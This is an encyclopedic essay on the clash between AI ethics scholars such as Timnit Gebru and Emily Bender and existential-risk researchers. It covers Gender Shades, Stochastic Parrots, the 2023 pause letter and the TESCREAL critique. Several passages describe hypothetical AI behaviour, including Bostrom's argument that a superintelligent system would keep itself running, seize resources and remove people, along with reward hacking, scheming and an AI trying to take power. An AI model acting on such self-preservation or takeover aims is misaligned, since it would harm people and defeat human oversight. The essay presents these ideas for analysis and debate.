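# AI ethics scholars' challenge to the expertise of existential-risk researchers

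## The two groups of researchers before 2023

Existential risk from artificial intelligence, or x-risk, is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. X-risk researchers, the people who study it or warn of it, include philosophers, computer scientists and employees of AI companies. AI ethics scholars study the present harms of AI systems and the companies behind them, such as biased decisions, surveillance, exploited labour and concentrated power. Since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, several well-known AI ethics scholars have argued that x-risk researchers lack the relevant expertise, speak from an ideology and draw attention away from present harms. Prominent critics include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the philosopher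 Émile Torres.

The dispute tends to conflate four questions: who understands AI systems, who can forecast them, who is independent of the companies that build them, and who gets heard. Someone can have a strong claim on one of these and a weak claim on another. Both groups had made their claims well before 2023, mostly by doing very different work.

### Gender Shades and the superintelligence argument

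AI ethics scholars can point to measurements of products already on sale, and to linguistics, social science and work alongside the people those products affect. The best-known measurement is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm at the time. Light-skinned people made up about 80% or more of the two existing photograph collections they examined, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. They then calculated the error rate for each group.

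| Error rate | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that quoted only its overall figure could have presented any of these programs as fit for everybody. Photo quality was the most obvious other explanation for the differences, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the count on the South African members alone, whose portraits were of good and consistent quality and whose skin types varied most. In that group, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. The study left face recognition, meaning the matching of a face to a name, to future work, though people often describe it as a test of that. Its figures describe the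 products as they stood in April and May 2017.

X-risk research got its early standing from a different kind of work. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) reasoned about machines that nobody had built. By "intelligence" he means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill can serve any purpose, so in principle almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, even one as pointless as calculating the digits of pi. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. His instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of final goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as staying in operation, keeping the goal unaltered and acquiring resources. Together, the two theses imply that a machine built to calculate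 pi, if it reasoned far better than any human, would in many situations have reason to take all the resources it could get and to remove whatever might interfere, including people, even if it had no malice towards them.

Bostrom hedges this more than his critics and some of his admirers tend to remember. He notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which would be easy to build. He also allows that an agent surrounded by rivals of similar power might not find expansion worthwhile. His argument is conditional. It depends on whether anyone will build a system that pursues a goal so single-mindedly, and whether such a system would be powerful enough that others couldn't stop it. A philosopher or a decision theorist (someone who studies rational choice) is well placed to check the reasoning, but has no special authority on these two questions, which belong to machine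 learning and forecasting.

X-risk researchers moved into machine learning. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophers' worries into an engineering agenda. The paper's five problems include reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, which is about how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. After the paper appeared, it was no longer accurate to describe the x-risk camp as philosophers with no technical work, though such work also tied some of its members more closely to AI companies.

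### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller also measured how often researchers in the two fields write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp, compared with the 21.5% expected if the camp labels had been random.

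The gap is real, but less sharp than those numbers suggest. By the study's own classification, 51% of the same authors had published work that matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller emphasize a small elite of go-betweens, with the best-connected 1% of authors on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled at random. The study's "safety" category also includes people who work on reward hacking but do not fear extinction, so it does not isolate existential-risk researchers.

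*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, found that the two fields have shared concerns despite their separate author lists. Both care about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They differ more in timing, since ethics papers deal with tangible harm and injustice, while safety papers deal mostly with risks they anticipate from growing capabilities. AI ethics scholars object that speculation about catastrophe takes resources from people whom AI is harming now. On the safety side, engineers object, as Roytburg and Miller report, that a demand for "justice" is hard to turn into a change to a model.

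### Stochastic Parrots and Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. She, Bender and several others drafted a paper on large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text to predict missing or following words. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked how big such models should get. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance; the parrot repeats without understanding.)

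"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" urged researchers to weigh environmental harm and financial cost before building language models. An earlier study had estimated that training one model, together with an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. That procedure used an unusual amount of energy. Training Google's BERT, a standard model of the time, took about as much as a flight across America. The paper's stronger criticism was that the people harmed by the emissions were unlikely to benefit from the models. Residents of the Maldives face rising seas, while companies train their largest models for English and not for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives.

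They argued that adding more web text to training data doesn't make the data more representative. OpenAI had gathered the data for its model GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of the site's American users were men and 64% were under 30. Filtering can skew the data further. The makers of one large collection removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and probably lost a lot of writing by gay and transgender people as a result. Undocumented data can't be audited, so Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

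"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its name from its claim that language pairs form with meaning, and that a model trained on text gets only the form. Readers supply the meaning, the paper argues, because they are so used to guessing at the intentions behind words that they find intentions where there are none. Part of this is a thesis about what meaning is, which no test score could settle. But the paper also makes a claim about what language models can do, which is that they succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. The range of such tasks has since turned out to be very large, so someone can accept the paper's whole theory of meaning and still get little help from it in forecasting the technology.

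These criticisms were aimed at the race to build larger models, in which Google was a leading competitor, not at x-risk researchers. Google's managers objected before the paper came out. By Gebru's account, a vice-president summoned her to a meeting in November 2020 at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it within about a week, and nobody would tell her who had written the objections. She replied with a six-page document, was told again to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names, and wrote a furious message to an internal mailing list. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the message, which includes the line "I've seen how my expertise has been completely dismissed." On 2 December she announced that Google had forced her out. Fortune (2020) reported her explanation that managers had told her the message was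 inconsistent with a manager's duties and had ended her employment immediately.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account in an email that Platformer also printed. He wrote that the authors had allowed one day for a review that should take two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting. He also said the paper ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted in the review, and wrote that she would otherwise leave and work on an end date. Dean said Google was accepting her resignation.

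These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gebru tweeted that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she got back. Offering to leave later, on terms still to be agreed, is quite different from resigning that day, though Google could fairly answer that she had raised the idea. Dean's criticism of the paper looks weaker. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft did mention efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, and argued that they fell short. The article also quotes Google researcher Nicolas Le Roux, who said the company had checked his submissions for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. NDTV reported that Dean later told staff he was sorry for how he had handled Gebru's exit.

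Two weeks after she left, Gebru called in an MIT Technology Review interview for much more research outside company control, and for choices beyond corporations and the American military's research agency. A year to the day after her departure, she opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021) puts its initial budget at $3.7 million. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists its funders as the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations, and quotes Gebru as saying that "AI needs to be brought back down to earth."

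DAIR rests on the idea that living with a technology's effects is a form of expertise in it. One early project used satellite images to study how apartheid's segregation persists in where South Africans live. Its researcher, Raesetje Sefala, grew up in a township, and Gebru stressed in the Associated Press article *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022) that Sefala was not "studying some other community and swooping in." Such experience can show a researcher what to look for and which harms outsiders miss. It is much less useful for judging whether a future system will escape human control, though the same is true of much academic training.

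### Effective altruism and its donors

X-risk research got its money from a different source, the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, giving equal weight to people wherever they live. Many also give equal weight to people whenever they live. Longtermism, a name that the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined around 2017, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its proponents argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that we can affect how their lives go, or whether they live at all.

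Simple arithmetic then gives extinction great weight. If the future could hold a trillion lives, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth a million lives in expectation (10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶). Critics distrust reasoning in which a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous stake outweighs a guaranteed benefit to people in need today. Many longtermists reply that the probabilities are not tiny, and that they are asking for ordinary caution, like wearing a seatbelt. If they are right, the case for caution doesn't require longtermism, because extinction would kill everyone now alive. The dispute therefore depends heavily on the forecast, and less on moral philosophy than either side implies.

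The largest of the movement's funders was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It chose causes by three tests: how much is at stake, how little others are spending, and how likely money is to help. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced that AI risk would become a major priority. He rated it extremely well on the first test, well on the second, since hardly anyone else was funding the field, and reasonably well on the third. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he explained that he had in mind AI that might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial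 Intelligence* (2016), the biggest grant that year, $5.5 million, went to a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Open Philanthropy had so far spent about $7.5 million on AI risk.

Gebru attacked this influence in a 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, charging that the movement had shaped the AI research agenda and helped create a race to build harmful systems. This is a startling charge against donors who believed they were paying for protection against AI, and supporting it would take evidence about what the labs would have built without them. Roytburg and Miller cite the essay for a different charge, that fear of improbable catastrophes diverts talent, money and attention from harms already under way, most of all to marginalised people. Either charge could be true without the other. The early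 grants do not show one side taking money from the other, since the foundations that launched DAIR were not the donors behind Russell's centre. Losses of talent and attention are harder to trace, and grant records would not show them.

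## The 2023 pause letter and the dispute over who is an expert

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training any more powerful model for at least six months. If the laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause that outsiders could verify, the signatories wanted governments to impose one. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm from AI, and public funding for technical safety research. The letter never uses the word "extinction". It comes closest in two questions, about whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk losing control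 of civilisation.

By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute invited them to sign. Pranksters added some names to the early list, including Xi Jinping's, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

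### The footnote and the rebuttals

The letter opens with the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could gravely endanger society, and a footnote lists twelve works in support. The list is alphabetical, so the "Stochastic Parrots" paper by Bender, Gebru and their colleagues comes first. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper," Gebru wrote on Twitter, as NDTV reported.

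Bender answered at more length in a thread. She wrote that the paper had indeed warned against the rush to larger models, but that the risks were about people concentrating power, reproducing oppression, and damaging the environment and the supply of reliable information, never about AI being "too powerful". She also attacked the evidence for the letter's later claim that AI was becoming human-competitive at general tasks. The letter cites OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. Bender treated both as publicity. She agreed that the companies were in an out-of-control race, but denied that anybody had built or was building a "digital mind". She told policymakers to listen instead to people who study how companies and governments use technology to gain power, among them Ruha Benjamin,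 Safiya Noble and Gebru.

Bender and Gebru were right about the citation, because their paper is about the harms of models that, in their view, understand nothing, and so can't support a sentence about human-competitive intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the footnote in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Citing someone, he said, "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", which is what they denied. Of the footnote's twelve sources, four were books, one of them Tegmark's own, and five were papers listed without a journal or conference. Bender and Gebru's paper was one of the remaining three. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose paper was another, also objected to the letter's use of her work. She had argued that AI already in use could influence decisions about nuclear war and climate change.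 She told Reuters that AI didn't need to reach human-level intelligence to make those risks worse.

On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors (2023) replied to the letter in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Despite its critical tone, the statement backed watermarking and several of the letter's other recommendations, which they said they had made themselves in 2021. They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, and added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not make them either. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products generate, but they did not call for a pause. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants who face "digital border walls", artists whose work companies have taken, and workers with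 post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems.

Gebru and colleagues also overstated their case when they complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. The letter does not mention exploited workers or companies taking data without permission, but its signatories did raise propaganda and the power of technology executives, though mostly as future dangers. The Future of Life Institute's FAQs, published the same day as the DAIR statement, listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among harms that AI systems create. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* called the criticisms of the letter good and necessary but still backed a short pause. The two sides wanted many of the same things from regulation, and disagreed much more about whose warnings regulators should trust.

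The complaint that x-risk researchers lack expertise combines four charges: that they misunderstand language models, know little about how technology affects society, have weak scholarly standards, and have conflicts of interest.

### Do they understand language models?

Bender accused people who fear powerful AI of mistaking fluent text for a mind. Gebru and colleagues added that talking about AI this way is itself harmful, because it encourages people to trust a chatbot's answers and shifts blame from the company to the machine.

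Any charge that the people giving the warnings lack technical training is wrong. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks, the technology behind language models. The pause letter's other signatories included John Hopfield, who invented an early kind of neural network, and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and had just left Google.

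Some of those names added breadth more than technical authority. A commenter on the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* was heartened to see the philosopher David Chalmers and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced, so credentials can't settle the matter. Knowing how to build these systems also isn't enough to predict what they will be able to do. Padhraic Smyth, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who signed the pause letter, told Murray that researchers can write down the mathematics by which a model learns but lack the tools to work out what it is capable of afterwards.

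In July 2024 Bengio published an essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argued that critics who say AI only predicts the next word, or will never be conscious, conflate several ideas. He wrote that nobody knows whether a dangerous system would need consciousness, and that the danger depends on what the system can do and what it is trying to do.

AI systems' capabilities can at least be measured, and in 2023 the sceptics had a case. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later estimated that GPT-4 could reliably complete only software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes, which is far from human-competitive at general tasks. METR's main measure is the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving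 rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Bender would not accept this as evidence of reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argued that companies extrapolate from finite test sets, and that their claims are unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its answers. As in 2021, she thinks people read the reasoning into the text. In a BBC article in May 2026, she still described the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (summarised in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

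Her objection has some force against test scores, since a model may have met similar questions in training and a hopeful reader may give it too much credit. It is much weaker against the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsettled since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Claude could not have memorised the answer, because the problem was still open. The proof is also written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a generous reader can't make it work by supplying missing meaning. After several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, in *Lean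 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge did guide the approach, at least until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Still, the view that human-competitive AI was hype is no longer tenable. Bender can still deny that Claude has a mind, but the letter's warning did not depend on its having one.

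None of this establishes that AI is likely to cause extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that someone in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would come to outperform people at most work, a 10% chance that such AI would pursue aims that threaten everybody, and a 10% chance that people would then fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of all three. If that person is now certain of the first step, the result rises only to 1%. It should probably rise further, because a more capable system would be harder to stop. But a proof in number theory is very little evidence of what aims a system would pursue if it were unconstrained. The proof also comes from a setting with instant, reliable feedback and no opponents, whereas an AI system that tried to take power from people would face many opponents, and a public failure would usually ruin its chances.

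### Do they understand society?

Whether people could stop a dangerous system depends on companies, governments and armies, and on who puts AI in charge of what. Computer scientists have no special knowledge of these. This gives some weight to the charge that x-risk researchers know too little about how technology affects society. Hanna and Bender, writing in Scientific American in August 2023, wanted AI policy to rest on solid research into the harm that people do with the technology, and they explicitly included social science. (Alex Hanna is DAIR's director of research.)

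The pause letter's signatories included social scientists, among them the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political theorist Danielle Allen and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. But most signatories did not help draft the letter, so these signatures don't show that social science informed the letter's argument.

Hinton made the dispute worse in May 2023, when a CNN interviewer brought up Gebru and he replied that her concerns were less "existentially serious" than the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. It is hard to dispute that a takeover would be worse, but his comparison leaves out how likely the two outcomes are, and the harms that Gebru studies have already happened. It was also a poor answer to someone who had lost her job at his former company in a dispute over her research.

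The better reply is that expertise on present harms is not expertise in forecasting. A researcher who can show that a hiring program discriminates knows a lot about that program and the firms that use it, but that doesn't tell her whether a system ten years from now will escape human control. Her confidence that it won't deserves no more deference than anybody else's. The same is true of the people who build neural networks. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do better within five years, but five years later there was a shortage of radiologists. Bengio's 2024 essay responds to critics who dismiss the risk because nobody can estimate it reliably. He is right that the lack of an estimate doesn't make the risk zero, but it also means that his standing as a scientist gives only limited support to his own worry.

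Dori-Hacohen's work suggests a more productive way to combine the two kinds of knowledge. If existing AI can distort decisions about nuclear weapons, then someone who studies how misinformation spreads or how officials come to rely on software can contribute to the study of existential risk. The pause letter cited her paper on this subject but made very little use of it.

### Are their scholarly standards weak?

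The most detailed evidence here comes from Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher of technology and society, and four colleagues at Princeton. They began in 2022 by looking at whom Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid, when the cryptocurrency billionaire was putting large sums into longtermist causes. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had known people in this circle for years and thought of them as close-knit but marginal. She wanted to see how the money would affect them. She had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community dissolved within a year, but it kept growing after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt.

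*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examined four ways the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Each activity supports the others. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, take career advice from the community, join an AI company and then use the forums' research at work. Because members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach people who have never heard of the forums.

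Ahmed said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that many members of the AI safety community had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, with some from physics and philosophy, and that they read the same few books. Ahmed added that they posted research on forums without peer review, and that others built on it very quickly because they thought the problem was urgent.

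The way a belief spread affects how much its popularity counts as evidence, though it doesn't show whether the belief is true. A hundred people who learned an argument from the same three books did not reach it independently. This is a reason to discount agreement within the existential-risk community, but it applies less to someone like Hinton, who reached his view late in a long career outside it.

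The study also has a large gap, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other groups, including AI ethics scholars. They therefore can't say whether the AI safety community is more closed than its critics, who may be closed too. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, and one of the editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's papers. She and her co-editor explained that critical work about power had trouble getting past reviewers elsewhere. They may well be right, but AI safety researchers give a similar reason for going around the usual journals.

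Some of the sharpest criticism has come from close to the field. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* appeared in Transformer, an outlet whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the field's largest donors. It describes researchers who live, work and socialise together, and a leading forum that admits only people its existing members trust. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, keep rediscovering known methods because they ignore mainstream venues. The article also quotes a paper that compares research on AI "scheming" with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers tended to find the language abilities they badly wanted to see.

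AI safety researchers reply that peer review is too slow and not very good. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and the models change in that time. Most machine-learning research now circulates as preprints anyway. These are fair reasons to publish early, but weak reasons never to submit the work to outsiders. Colleagues outside academia told the computer scientist David Krueger that they didn't do so partly because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

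*What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship across 200 papers and found a good deal of collaboration between institutions, although Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were more inward-looking than universities and non-profits. But the papers were hand-picked to represent what practitioners regard as the field's canon, so the study offers little evidence about contact with people outside the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge the results.

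### Do they have conflicts of interest?

Elon Musk was the obvious target for the letter's critics. His foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other donor on its list, according to PC Gamer. He signed the letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former co-lead at Google and a co-author of the DAIR statement, told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". Tegmark answered that Musk had played no role in drafting the letter, and found it "hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition. Mitchell also worked in the industry, at the AI company Hugging Face.

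The extinction statement raised a broader suspicion that AI companies were using warnings as publicity, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it. A company that warns that its product could end the world is also advertising the product's power. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* describes an open letter in which Gebru, Noble and others objected that technology executives and their publicity departments had defined media coverage of the risks for too long. The suspicion is reasonable for executives, but it doesn't explain the warnings from Bengio and Russell, who work at universities, or from the DeepMind researchers who signed the pause letter and so asked their own employer to stop its most valuable work.

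It also fits badly with how at least one company has treated its own researchers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they doubted they could publish. A former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for discussion of its downsides. If that is typical, company research is more likely to understate the danger than to exaggerate it.

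The conflict of interest is still a serious problem because the companies produce so much of the research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the major American universities it tracked. This is a strong argument for the outside audits that the pause letter demanded and the compulsory disclosure that Gebru and colleagues wanted, though the conflict of interest is weak evidence that the risk is imaginary.

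The companies' interests may be clearest in what their people are willing to ask for. A July 2026 statement called on Washington to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world "pace" AI development (Fortune, 2026). It singled out the danger of AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can control, but it did not call for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with third-party backing.

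## The TESCREAL argument and its critics

People with no stake in an AI company can still have an ideology that biases their judgment. In 2023 Gebru and Torres argued that one ideology drives both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system as capable as people at most intellectual tasks, and the warnings that AGI could kill everyone. They called this ideology TESCREAL, after the initials of seven movements.

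The acronym started as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), a public conversation between the two, Torres recalled that they had been drafting a paper about influential figures in AI, and that listing everyone's affiliations had become unmanageable. Bostrom alone was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, was close to a leading cosmist, the rationalists and the effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. The word caught on before the paper came out. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) noted that the investor Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

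| Movement | Main idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically | Term 1957, movement late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and growth can expand without limit, helped by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will surpass people and bring an abrupt break in history | Term 1991 |
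| Cosmism (modern) | Our successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; here, the community around the website LessWrong | LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can with their money or effort | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Late 2010s |

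Most of these dates come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online summary of the paper.

### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres published the finished paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in First Monday in April 2024. The journal published Ahmed's study of the AI safety community the same month. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the drive for AGI descend from British and American eugenics. According to Jaiswal (2025), *The TESCREAL Bundle* uses three kinds of source: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These are good sources for what prominent people believed and whom they paid, but poor evidence of how common a belief is among the many thousands of people who work on AI, which would take a survey to measure.

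Gebru and Torres begin their history with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children, and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a template. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, who became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, used the name "transhumanism" for the idea that humanity could transcend itself. Gebru and Torres then describe a second wave of eugenics, based on genetic engineering and other new technologies. Its supporters said these could improve people within a single generation, and presented enhancement as a personal choice.

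The Extropians and other modern transhumanists belong to this second wave, and some of them came to see AI as a way to achieve its aims. Ben Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted to build "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Gebru said in the Truthdig conversation that she had expected an indirect connection with eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one.

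Gebru and Torres say that the seven movements share four features. The first is this common ancestry and an overlapping membership. The second is a belief in both utopia and apocalypse. In *Superintelligence*, for example, Bostrom warns that an AGI with the wrong goals would by default bring doom, but says people should still build one with the right goals.

The third feature is a set of discriminatory attitudes. Torres came across a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 as a 23-year-old student, for which he has since apologised. The email became the starting point of Truthdig's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023). Torres also found leading longtermists approvingly citing Charles Murray, who is notorious for his claims about race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that would have deducted points from a candidate with an average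 IQ. All this reflects badly on the people concerned. But Gebru and Torres call the attitudes "pervasive", and a collection of the worst statements from several communities over thirty years can't establish that without a comparison with other groups of similar size.

The last feature is influence through wealthy donors, including Musk, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the investor Peter Thiel.

### Does the bundle hold together?

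The historical link to eugenics is clearest for transhumanism, since Huxley championed both, and least clear for effective altruism, which began with global poverty. *Against TESCREALISM*, a 2023 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, objects that the argument treats eugenics as something one movement can pass to another. The essay says, in effect, that having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather doesn't make someone a eugenicist. Anyone with enough freedom to choose the group can discredit anything by association, and the essay compares the acronym to "Demotism", a label that enemies of democracy use to group democracy with fascism and communism and then blame it for what the other two did.

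A belief's origins don't make it false, but they can be a reason to check it again, especially if people inherited it without much thought. An emphasis on ranking people by IQ should be checked in this way. But Bostrom's argument about dangerous machines concerns skill at finding means to ends, not IQ. Someone who thinks IQ tests are worthless can still ask what a machine with a great deal of that skill would do.

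*Against TESCREALISM* has its own lapses. Its author admits not knowing what about half of the movements are, and asserts that nearly any goal would lead a superintelligent machine to wipe out humanity, a considerably stronger claim than Bostrom's.

A different objection is that the seven groups disagree too much to count as one. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh agreed with some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of these philosophies and of the Silicon Valley elite, but compared the TESCREAL idea to a conspiracy theory. They argued that it joins philosophies with incompatible tenets and ignores the progressive wing of each, at a time when the left needs its own ideas about future technology. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said he has never met a cosmist. Some effective altruists mainly want to prevent extreme suffering,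 and at least one well-known member of that group, Brian Tomasik, opposes colonising space.

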